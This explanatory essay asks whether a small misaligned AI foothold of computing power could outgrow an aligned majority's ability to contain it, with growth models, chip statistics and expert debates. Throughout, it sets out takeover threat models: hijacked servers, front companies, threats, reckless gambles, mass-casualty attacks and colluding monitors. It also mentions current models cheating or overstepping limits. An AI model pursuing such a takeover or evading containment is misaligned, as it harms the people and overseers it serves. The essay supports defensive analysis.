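# Can a small misaligned AI foothold outgrow an aligned majority's ability to contain it?

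## What is a foothold, and what would it mean to contain one?

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Suppose one controls a thousandth of the world's AI computing power without anyone's permission, while people and the AI systems that do serve them control the rest. A misaligned system's foothold is the first resources it controls without permission (computers, money, accounts, running copies of itself). The aligned majority is everyone on the other side, a collection of companies, governments and individuals with no single plan. Could the foothold grow faster than the majority could find it and shut it down?

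One answer is that the small side outgrows the majority's ability to contain it. A system that can turn computers into money, and money into more computers, grows in proportion to what it already has. If it started with one thousandth of today's stock of computers and doubled its holdings every month, after ten months it would have 1,024 times as many, or about as many as today's whole stock. On this view, the majority's lead amounts to about ten doublings, and the majority may not notice that anything is wrong for much of that time.

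The other answer is that the large side's advantage holds. Its money and computing power compound too, and one percent of what it has is about ten times everything the foothold has, so it could outspend the foothold on security many times over while giving up little. The foothold also has to hide, while the large side has the law and the chip factories on its side.

The case assumes that all the other AI systems are loyal, which favors the majority. If many of them shared the misaligned system's flaw, counting stolen computers would badly understate the problem.

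### How much is one thousandth?

AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, defines a chip's H100-equivalents as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the number for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

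The total has risen substantially since then. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though this estimate is rough because some of the sites were unfinished. One thousandth of the total was about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and probably more than 40,000 by the second half of 2026. The 2025 figure is more reliable, so the examples that follow use 20,000 "chips", meaning H100-equivalents.

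Twenty thousand chips is a lot of hardware. In August 2024 the largest data center in Epoch AI's records held 80,000. Epoch AI estimated that by mid-2026 a site Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached roughly 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and $35 billion in capital costs. At that site's cost and power per chip, 20,000 chips would cost about $1 billion and draw about 31 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. A misaligned system that began with one hijacked server of eight H100s would have to double its holdings more than eleven times to reach 20,000 chips, so the case of one thousandth assumes that the system has already grown considerably.

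Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes chips smuggled in despite American export controls, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents respectively.

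| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Thousandths of the 20 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| The foothold in the example | 20,000 | 1 |
| Chips smuggled into China (median estimate) | 660,000 | 33 |
| Anthropic (rented) | 1.2 million | 60 |
| OpenAI (rented) | 1.7 million | 87 |
| Meta (owned) | 2.3 million | 115 |
| Google (owned) | 5 million | 250 |
| The five largest owners together | 14.2 million | 710 |

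A foothold is defined by what a misaligned system controls, but who owns the hardware affects how easily defenders can shut it down. If the system hijacks Google's servers, it controls them, but Google still owns them and can switch them off as soon as it finds out. Chips that the system bought through a front company are harder to shut down, because nobody else can switch them off directly and defenders would need a court order or the help of the building's landlord.

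Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total, covers only specialized AI chips from five large designers, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It leaves out ordinary servers, home computers and money, all of which could be part of a foothold. Newer chips also have better memory and connections, so the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold by the 8-bit measure, according to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the practical size of a foothold made of old chips.

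### Growth, removal and reproduction

A side's share is its resources divided by the total that both sides hold. Share can fall while a foothold stands still or even grows. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, a foothold that stays at 20,000 chips drops from one thousandth to less than four ten-thousandths. It would need 52,000 chips at the end of the year just to be where it started. (How much faster it would have to grow to overtake the majority follows from a short formula, which comes later.)

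A foothold's growth rate is the proportional increase in its resources per unit of time, before losses to defenders. A foothold of 20,000 chips that gains 2,000 in a month is growing at 10% a month. If growth compounds continuously, its doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, or 6.9 months. With monthly compounding it is 7.3 months, but the difference is too small to matter here. The world's stock, which grows 2.6-fold a year, doubles in a little under nine months.

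The removal rate is the fraction of a foothold that defenders shut down per unit of time. If they shut down 4% a month, a foothold that grows at 10% a month has a net growth rate of only 6% and takes eleven or twelve months to double. Defenders' removal capacity is the largest absolute amount they can shut down in a given time. A team that can investigate and close 500 chips' worth of accounts a month removes 10% of a foothold of 5,000 chips but only 1% of a foothold of 50,000.

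Epidemiologists combine growth and removal into one number, the reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases each case produces before it ends. For AI, it is the average number of new copies each copy sets up before it is removed. The population grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, set out a minimal model of AI populations that makes the reproduction number easy to calculate. In each round, every copy tries to set up more copies, for example by breaking into a computer, and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ new copies on average. In the same round, a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears because their computing budget runs out, their access lapses or defenders find them. A population of *N* copies therefore changes by *N*(κ*q* − μ) per round on average, and grows only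 if *q* exceeds μ/κ. Since a copy lasts 1/μ rounds on average, its reproduction number is κ*q*/μ.

If κ = 2 and μ = 0.25, a copy lasts four rounds. If 10% of attempts succeed, the reproduction number is 0.8, and a thousand copies become 950 after one round. If 15% succeed, it is 1.2, and a thousand become 1,050. Small changes in skill on either side can turn decline into growth. In this version, the proportional change is the same whether there are ten copies or ten thousand at the start.

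The number of copies does matter once they work together. Crawley and Tanaka let the chance of success rise with the size of the group, as it might if copies pooled discoveries and divided the work. Suppose ten cooperating copies succeed 10% of the time and a hundred succeed 15% of the time, with κ and μ as before. The group of ten then dies out and the group of a hundred grows, although no single copy is any more capable. There is a critical size somewhere between the two, below which a group shrinks and above which it grows. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and make no numerical forecast. Two of their simplifications favor the foothold, since computers to take over never become scarce in the model and a large population is no more likely to be discovered than a small one. They point out that scarcity and the risk of discovery could both change with population size.

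Their count also leaves out parts of a foothold. A stolen password or a copied file adds nothing to *N* until it results in another active system that can help add more. That is sensible for studying reproduction, but a misaligned system with plenty of money and few running copies still has a foothold, and perhaps a dangerous one.

### Elimination, coexistence, takeover

Containing a foothold means keeping it at or below a tolerable size. The majority can succeed either by eliminating the foothold or by keeping it from growing past that size.

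The aligned majority could eliminate the foothold, leaving no running copies and nothing from which to restart them. It is difficult to establish that nothing is left to restart from. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, notes that the weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) come to about one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Barnett is writing about states that have to prove to one another that they have deleted a dangerous model, and he thinks this may be infeasible. Defenders against a foothold don't have to prove anything to a rival, but they have the same trouble verifying that every copy is gone, so they could shut down all the copies they know of and still have to watch for more.

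The foothold could also persist at a low level. Suppose it grows at 10% a month and larger footholds are easier to spot, so defenders remove 5% a month when it has 10,000 chips and 15% a month when it has 30,000. Growth and removal cancel at around 20,000 chips. Above that size, defenders cut the foothold back faster than it grows, and below it the foothold recovers. This is stable coexistence, and it counts as containment only if it is tolerable for a misaligned AI to control 20,000 chips. An AI that has stopped growing can still do harm with the resources it has. It can also wait for a resource jump, a single action such as a very large theft that multiplies its resources at once.

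In a takeover, the foothold grows beyond the majority's power to reduce it and eventually holds most of the resources. The point of no return may come long before the foothold has half of everything. The defenders in the earlier example can remove at most 500 chips a month. If the foothold grows 10% a month, then at 4,000 chips it gains 400 and loses 500, so it shrinks. At 6,000 it gains 600 and loses 500, so it keeps growing. The tipping point is 5,000 chips, or 0.025% of the world's stock. If the foothold passed that point and the defense didn't change, the majority would eventually lose, even though it held more than 99.9% of the chips when the foothold crossed the threshold.

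### Why a large share does not settle the matter

The majority would increase its capacity beyond 500 chips a month if it understood what was happening. People who disagree about this question mostly disagree about how soon the majority would understand, how much it would then commit, and how fast the foothold can grow.

The same example illustrates all three. If the foothold has 4,000 chips and nobody acts, it passes the tipping point in the third month, so defenders who would win by starting today would lose if they started in three months with the same means. The response delay is the time it takes to recognize a foothold (the detection lag) plus the time it then takes to act effectively. If the majority doubles its removal capacity to 1,000 chips a month, the tipping point rises to 10,000 chips and the defenders have almost ten months. How far capacity can rise depends on the mobilized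 fraction, the part of the majority's resources that it actually uses for defense. But if the foothold grows at 30% a month, even the doubled capacity fails above about 3,300 chips, which the foothold already has. The outcome therefore also depends on relative growth, which is how fast the foothold expands compared with the majority and its defenses.

The majority's share of computing power sets only an upper limit on what it could mobilize for containment. Nearly all of that power is busy with other work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving about one billion users. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which ads and posts people see. None of this computing power is used to look for footholds. Defense also requires people to read the logs and someone with the authority to cut off a customer's access.

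A foothold needs few chips to keep running. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that it can then run on only a few. At eight chips a copy, 20,000 chips would run 2,500 copies, and defenders who removed 99% of the chips would still leave enough for 25. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett collects. A foothold that could use these improvements would become more capable on the same chips even as its share of all chips fell, though the majority would have the improvements too and could probably apply them to more hardware.

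Barnett argues that the absolute quantity of untracked chips matters, because governments could track a large share of the world's chips and still fail if the remainder were big enough for a dangerous project. He also observes that, weighted by performance, the vast majority of AI chips currently sit in relatively few large data centers. This concentration makes it considerably easier for a majority to know where its computers are and what they are doing.

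## Why might a majority be expected to keep its lead?

A much larger actor can do whatever a small actor can, many times over. Suppose the foothold has 20,000 chips out of a stock of 20 million. If that is enough to earn money, break into computers or design better software, then so is each of the other 999 blocks of 20,000. Unless the foothold has a method that no one else can use, it should grow no faster than the rest, and its share should stay at one thousandth.

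### Copying the minority

Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. Shares are never negative and add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Which actions earn the largest shares may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

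Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition, and the last player has settled on a strategy, such as taking one action with 30% probability and another with 70%. Each coalition member can copy that strategy by independently choosing an action with the same probabilities. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects a hundredth of the prize and the coalition expects 99 hundredths. The unknown fact makes no difference, because anything that helps the outsider's strategy helps the copies equally. In general, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average. It splits into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group copies that side's strategy.

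A narrow majority can lose if it doesn't divide evenly into pairs. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group divides. (If all five pick the same color, nobody pays.) Two players who team up and pick different colors always come out ahead of the other three. If the three all pick blue, the team loses one dollar and wins four. If they split two and one, the team loses one dollar and wins a dollar and a half. Two of the three can form a pair that copies the team, but then the leftover player loses a dollar and each pair gains fifty cents. When the minority is only one in a thousand, the majority has too few leftover players for this to matter.

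Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He argues that people can benefit from copying a misaligned AI's plans even though the two want different things, because both first need flexible influence, such as money, computers and knowledge, which helps with almost any goal. People can gather this influence now and decide later how to use it. If a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, the people who hold the other 99% can act as 99 groups of the same size, each gathering influence the way the AI does, and together they should end up with about 99% of it.

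Copying only preserves each side's share, though. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, a foothold that keeps its one-thousandth share grows just as fast, and it could pass whatever size the majority finds tolerable. But Christiano points out that the majority can do better than copy, for instance by coordinating to shut down misaligned systems. Taylor gives an extreme example of coordination, a game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular of *k* actions. The majority can choose an action at random and have all its members take it. An outsider guesses right only one time in *k*, so the minority gets almost nothing. Property is a little like this, since owning a data center is worth much less if no court, bank or power company recognizes the owner.

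### Where copying fails

The majority has to know something about the minority's strategy before it can copy it. Even then, copying faces what Taylor calls a major problem, because good moves in the real world depend on an actor's situation, while the actions in the game do not. A foothold inside one company's network might grow by exploiting a password it found there, which the other 999 groups don't have. They would have to copy a more general way of turning their own situation into resources, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to infer that from another agent's behavior.

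Taylor's proof also assumes the majority knows the minority's strategy before anyone acts. If a move works only for whoever makes it first, or depends on surprise, copying it afterwards is useless. And the guarantee is an average, so in a winner-takes-all contest, an expected share of 99% could mean a 1% chance of losing everything.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and five of them bear on a small misaligned actor.

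A majority's lead in resources may not protect it from threats. An AI that doesn't mind a ruined planet can threaten to ruin it, and the people who live there can't credibly make the same threat back. The AI might then extract concessions out of proportion to its resources.

Recklessness works in a similar way. An actor with a thousandth of the world's resources would multiply its expected share by ten if it took a gamble with a 1% chance of winning everything and a 99% chance of losing everything. The same gamble would cut the majority's expected share from 99.9% to 1%. The majority could copy the gamble but never would, and it still loses everything if the small actor wins.

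People are also physically fragile. They need food, clean air and working hospitals, while an AI needs electricity and hardware. A pathogen that killed most people would leave the computers intact, so it wouldn't threaten both sides equally even if both had it.

A misaligned system may find it easier to coordinate, because copies of one model can share a single goal, while the majority consists of rival companies and governments. This disadvantage matters less when the majority copies the minority's strategy than when it tries to stop the foothold. Copying requires coordination only within groups the size of the minority, as Taylor notes, but a worldwide search for stolen computers requires much more.

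The last exception is that people spend resources on other things. Suppose the AI spends its whole 1% on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99% on it and the rest on living. The AI's share of the resources competing for influence is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. On the same assumptions, a foothold of one thousandth would have a share of about 1%, and the two sides would be about equal if people spent only a thousandth of their resources on influence. Christiano treats the loss as a one-time handicap. That seems right if people fall behind once and afterwards invest as heavily as the AI does. But if they save less than the AI every year, the AI grows faster than they do every year, and its share keeps rising.

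Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much policing would offset the handicap of sharing resources with people. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a fraction *x* to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take a fraction σ of its resources. A misaligned variant therefore keeps 1 − σ*q* on average, while an aligned one keeps 1 − *x*, so the misaligned variant spreads only if σ*q* is less than *x*.

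The more aligned systems leave to people, the more monitors must take from misaligned systems for the majority to keep its lead. If aligned systems leave 10%, it is enough to catch a quarter of the misaligned ones and take half of what each of those holds, since the expected loss is 12.5%. If aligned systems leave 90%, as in Christiano's example, monitors who caught nine in ten and took everything would only break even.

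A tipping point appears when the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them may be misaligned too. Mohseni assumes that detection falls in proportion to the rise in the misaligned share. With the 10% and 12.5% figures above, misaligned variants die out if they start below a fifth of the population and take over if they start above it. A foothold of one thousandth is far below that threshold, so its small size is a disadvantage in this model. But the model's monitors have unlimited capacity, unlike a team that can close only 500 chips' worth of accounts a month. Mohseni also expects detection to get harder as systems become more capable, and recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

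### Relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He compares it to North Korea, which is believed to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. That arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

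Barak roughly equates AI's intelligence with computing power and divides its uses into attack, defense and ordinary business. Better AI multiplies what both attackers and defenders can do, so the present order should last as long as defenders have much more computing power. Barak therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures at all times. In this argument, the fraction of its computing power that the majority devotes to defense matters much more than the total it holds.

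North Korea is an imperfect comparison. Other countries can deter it because they know where it is and its government wants to survive, whereas a foothold may have no known location and may not care about retaliation. Other countries also coexist with North Korea's government rather than removing it, partly because it can threaten its neighbors.

A reader who replied to the forum version of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* raised a different problem. Superintelligent systems might compress a century of technological progress into five years, and that progress would include many very lethal technologies. The aligned systems would need to develop a defense against each one in time. If there were ten such technologies and the defenders had a 95% chance of handling each, their chance of failing against at least one would be about 40%. That figure assumes the ten outcomes are independent, and it would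 be lower if success against one made success against the others more likely.

Barak replied that this treats the required ratio of defense to offense as infinite. If 50 biology experts tried to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 tried to foresee and prevent it, Barak thought the defenders would have a good chance of succeeding. Killing 99% of the population might also be ten times as hard as killing 90%. The reader agreed that the ratio is usually finite but said it can still be too high for defenders to achieve. For example, an asteroid defense is possible in principle, but nobody in 1825 could have built one in a few years.

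Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, challenged the numbers with the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. People and plants might have little natural defense against them. Greenblatt thought that if 50 experts could make them, the imbalance between offense and defense could be "well over 100x". Another participant expected mirror bacteria to be too hard to make and ultimately possible to counter. Barak, who is not a biologist, said that such scenarios were hard to argue about and that intelligence might not be the main limit on either side.

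Greenblatt also doubted that an attacker would need to kill almost everyone. Suppose an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroyed 99.95% of its adversaries. If their usable resources fell in proportion, the survivors would have about 0.05% of the original total, half as much as the AI. The AI could then outgrow them. This is the most direct route from a 0.1% foothold to a majority, and the foothold does not have to grow at all. Even so, Greenblatt agreed that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI more capable than they are, and guessed that defense would not be at a great disadvantage in the long run.

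### How many defenders per attacker?

Barak and Greenblatt partly disagree about a number. Call it the required ratio: the resources defenders need for each unit the attacker uses. A majority with 999 times the foothold's resources can meet a required ratio of 10 by committing about 1% of what it has, and a ratio of 100 by committing about 10%. At a ratio of 1,000, even everything would not be enough. Barak's 5,000 experts against 50 are a ratio of exactly 100, so if that is what defense takes, Barak's optimism depends on the majority actually committing a tenth of its resources. (What majorities commit in practice is a separate matter, and usually much less.)

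The required ratio may change with the level of spending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports a finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that when both sides invest more in cybersecurity, the increase tends to help the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. Intuitively, the first few attackers find unfixed vulnerabilities, but a defender who keeps spending can eventually fix most of them. This favors a rich majority, provided that it spends its money on defense.

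*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an AI arms race in which attackers gain both by improving their attacks and by degrading the defender's AI tools. As the defender deploys more AI, attackers have more to degrade, so each extra unit of attack becomes more effective relative to each extra unit of defense. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose some of it by investing more. This is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which concerns both sides' spending rising together, whereas this effect appears when only the defender's spending rises. The effect implies that the majority's later spending buys less safety than its earlier spending, but it doesn't follow that the majority should spend less.

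Barak's later essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), is more guarded. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give even a small hospital a security staff that works around the clock. Attackers may adopt it sooner, so security could get worse in the short run. Barak is less sure that AI will favor defenders against biological weapons. The general claim now depends on good actors having far more computing power than bad ones and using it wisely.

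The majority also needs monitors it can trust. In the same essay Barak describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded", meaning that they cheat, misread instructions or overstep limits while working on the task they were given, but mostly don't pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that holds, one AI can watch another without much risk that the two will collude, and adding monitors improves the odds of catching a failure. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable systems will scheme. If the monitors colluded with the foothold, the majority's advantage in computing power would help it much less.

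### Who has to succeed every time?

The fullest argument that an aligned majority may not be enough is Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Byrnes grants that responsible organizations may have powerful, aligned systems, but doubts that these would protect everyone from a dangerous system built by someone careless. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them. An attacker can look for the weakest point among nuclear arsenals, defenses against disease and the food supply, while defenders have to protect them all.

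Defenders also work under restrictions that a misaligned system can ignore. They have to obey the law, respect property and keep people in charge of important decisions, which slows them down. Searching every private computer in the world for rogue copies might work, but no company could legally do it and few voters would accept it. So the majority could have better technology and still not use its most effective countermeasures.

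The law also gives the majority powers that a foothold lacks. Governments can cut off a data center's electricity or compel it to open its records, and five companies own most of the chips that governments would need to inspect. Barak points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments quickly imposed restrictions that would have seemed unthinkable a few years earlier. But they acted after the danger was obvious, and a foothold that stays hidden gives them no such reason to act.

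Byrnes's argument is strongest if a single successful attack can decide the outcome. It is weaker if a takeover takes many steps, because the attacker then has to succeed at all of them. Barak makes a related point about the misuse of AI models, which is that someone has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every request. If a foothold had to take a hundred risky steps, each with a 2% chance of exposing it, it would avoid exposure only about 13% of the time. If it needed five, it would avoid exposure about 90% of the time. Exposure helps the majority only if the majority can still act before the last step.

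## How much faster must a small share grow to overtake a large one?

The faster the foothold's share rises, the less time the majority has to act. If both sides grow at constant rates, a short formula gives the time until they are equal in size.

Suppose the foothold starts with a share *s* of all resources and grows at a rate *g*, while the majority starts with 1 − *s* and grows at a rate *G*. The ratio of the foothold's resources to the majority's is *s*/(1 − *s*) at the start, and it grows at the difference between the two rates, *g* − *G*. The sides reach parity when the ratio reaches one, which takes a time

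*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g* − *G*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the two rates are equal, the ratio never changes and parity never comes.

The formula is easiest to work in doublings. If a foothold doubles every three months and the majority doubles once a year, the foothold gains three doublings on the majority each year. Starting from a share of 0.1%, it has to gain about ten doublings to reach parity, which takes about 3.3 years. Starting from a share of one millionth, it has to gain about twenty, which takes about 6.6 years.

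A foothold that starts a thousand times smaller reaches parity only 3.3 years later, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting share. Defenders who destroyed 90% of the foothold and then left the rest alone would gain thirteen months. Halving the gap between the growth rates would double the wait from any starting point. The foothold's share also stays small for most of the wait. In the 3.3-year example, it takes thirteen months to reach 1% and is still only about 3% halfway to parity.

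The growth rates must be net of losses. With continuous compounding, a foothold that doubles every three months grows at 23% a month, and a majority that doubles every year grows at about 6% a month. If defenders steadily removed 17% of the foothold each month, its share would stop rising. If they removed 10%, they would delay parity from 3.3 years to almost eight.

The real majority grows faster than the one in this example, since the world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.6-fold a year. Against that, the foothold would need these growth rates:

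| Years to parity | Yearly growth needed from 0.1% | Doubling time | Yearly growth needed from one millionth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600-fold | 32 days | 2.6 million-fold | 17 days |
| 3 | 26-fold | 2.6 months | 260-fold | 1.5 months |
| 5 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 41-fold | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 5-fold | 5.1 months | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

### Running out of room

The formula assumes that the foothold keeps its faster rate all the way. In the 3.3-year example it grows a thousandfold relative to the majority, but the majority grows tenfold in the meantime, so the foothold has to grow ten-thousandfold without slowing down. (Whether actors usually slow down as they get larger is a separate question.)

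The supply of new chips also limits the foothold's growth. Suppose the world's total number of chips grows 2.6-fold a year whatever the foothold does, and the foothold starts with 20,000 of 20 million chips and doubles every three months. It needs about 1% of the new chips in its first year, 6% in its second and 36% in its third. In its fourth year it would need 1.2 billion new chips, but the world would add only about 560 million. Before the end of that year, it would have to slow down or start taking chips that the majority already has.

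Legitimate companies face the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share of the world's computing power quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years. Everyone else's computing power would meanwhile grow only about 2.2-fold a year on average. After that, the two companies could grow little faster than chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centers, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

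A logistic curve describes growth that begins exponentially and slows as it approaches a ceiling. The growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the current size, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the rate without any limit. When *N* is far below *K*, the growth rate is close to *r*. At half the ceiling it is half of *r*, and at the ceiling it is zero. Suppose a foothold of 20,000 chips would double every three months if nothing limited it, but can never hold more than 2 million, perhaps because only so many computers are badly secured.

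| Time | Chips with no ceiling | Chips with a ceiling of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 80,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 year | 320,000 | 278,000 |
| 2 years | 5.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 3 years | 82 million | 1.95 million |

An outside observer could not tell the two cases apart after six months, but after three years one foothold is 42 times as large as the other. Early growth is therefore weak evidence about whether a foothold will take over or hit a ceiling first. Defenders can lower the ceiling without finding any rogue copies, for instance by securing the computers that the foothold would have taken next.

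### How fast have real actors grown?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and 2.6-fold in the most recent year on record. It also found that quarterly additions of chips grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the stock will also settle near 2.5-fold a year.

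OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI, it rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. That is about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A foothold with 0.1% of the total that quadrupled every year would still need 24 years to catch up with a majority that tripled every year.

Revenue can grow much faster than hardware. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. If a foothold could increase its chips twelvefold a year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would go from 0.1% of the world's chips to parity in about four and a half years.

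Anthropic's revenue also shows how badly a short burst of growth can mislead. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion by early April, according to company statements that Willison (2026) collected. By the end of September it had reached about $71 billion, far below the $270 billion it would have reached by tripling every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it at $65 billion at the end of July, and Ehsan gives $81 billion for the end of October. It therefore rose by a quarter in three months, or about 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than the growth of the world's chips. The figure is volatile because Anthropic bases most of it on the latest 28 days, and it rose 14% in October alone. Anthropic warns investors that the growth will slow, possibly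 sharply.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue about when a simple extrapolation predicted. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that since each company had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those rates continued, Anthropic would be ahead by mid-2026, and by the end of July it was. A foothold would start much further behind. At those rates, a company half its rival's size catches up in about eight months, while a side with 0.1% of the combined total needs more than six years. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, and at that rate the smaller side would need nearly ten years.

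More money also doesn't bring a proportional number of chips. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, far more slowly than its recent revenue. Sellers may simply not have enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them grows three- to fourfold. A foothold that earned money quickly would be bidding against the majority for scarce hardware. (Whether crime could supply that money is another matter.)

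### Could one small project outgrow the world?

A majority that grows 2.6-fold a year is hard to outgrow through ordinary investment. The foothold would need a way of growing that the majority lacks or refuses to use. The most discussed candidate is an AI that improves itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid AI self-improvement.) In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's reasoning, "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins" whatever its initial disadvantage, which matches the parity formula.

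Yudkowsky expected a faster rate because an AI could redesign the system that does the designing. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not make natural selection work any better. People invented science and used it to make further discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could use each improvement to become better at finding the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a wheelbarrow whose speed increases with the distance it has already traveled, so that its progress becomes exponential instead of steady. In this argument, the acceleration starts only once the AI is capable enough to improve itself.

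Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until it can enter most industries at once and dominate them. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, came closest in real life. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. A small team working in secret has to find them all itself.

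Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to make the team itself more capable. He also pointed out that rivals can copy a good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend that foothold against other AIs.

In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson points out that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has jumped and stayed up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks all three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and notes that the gains were spread more equally each time. He concludes that one new influence, even self-redesign, is unlikely to let "a small project machine in a basement" take over the world in a weekend. Three cases are few to generalize from, and Hanson himself calls this evidence weak.

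By the parity formula, one server with eight of the world's 20 million chips would need to gain 21 doublings on everyone else to catch up in a weekend, or one every two and a quarter hours. No one buys data centers that fast. But Yudkowsky's argument was about the AI's design, which could improve on the hardware it already had, so its share of the world's chips might stay tiny while its abilities grew.

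AI development since then has mostly followed Hanson's picture. The leading systems come from companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power, and their advances spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best model with freely downloadable weights in October 2026 could hack as well as the best closed models could six or seven months earlier. Yudkowsky's feedback loop has also started to appear. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, though, and the research still needs chips, which OpenAI has been adding much more slowly.

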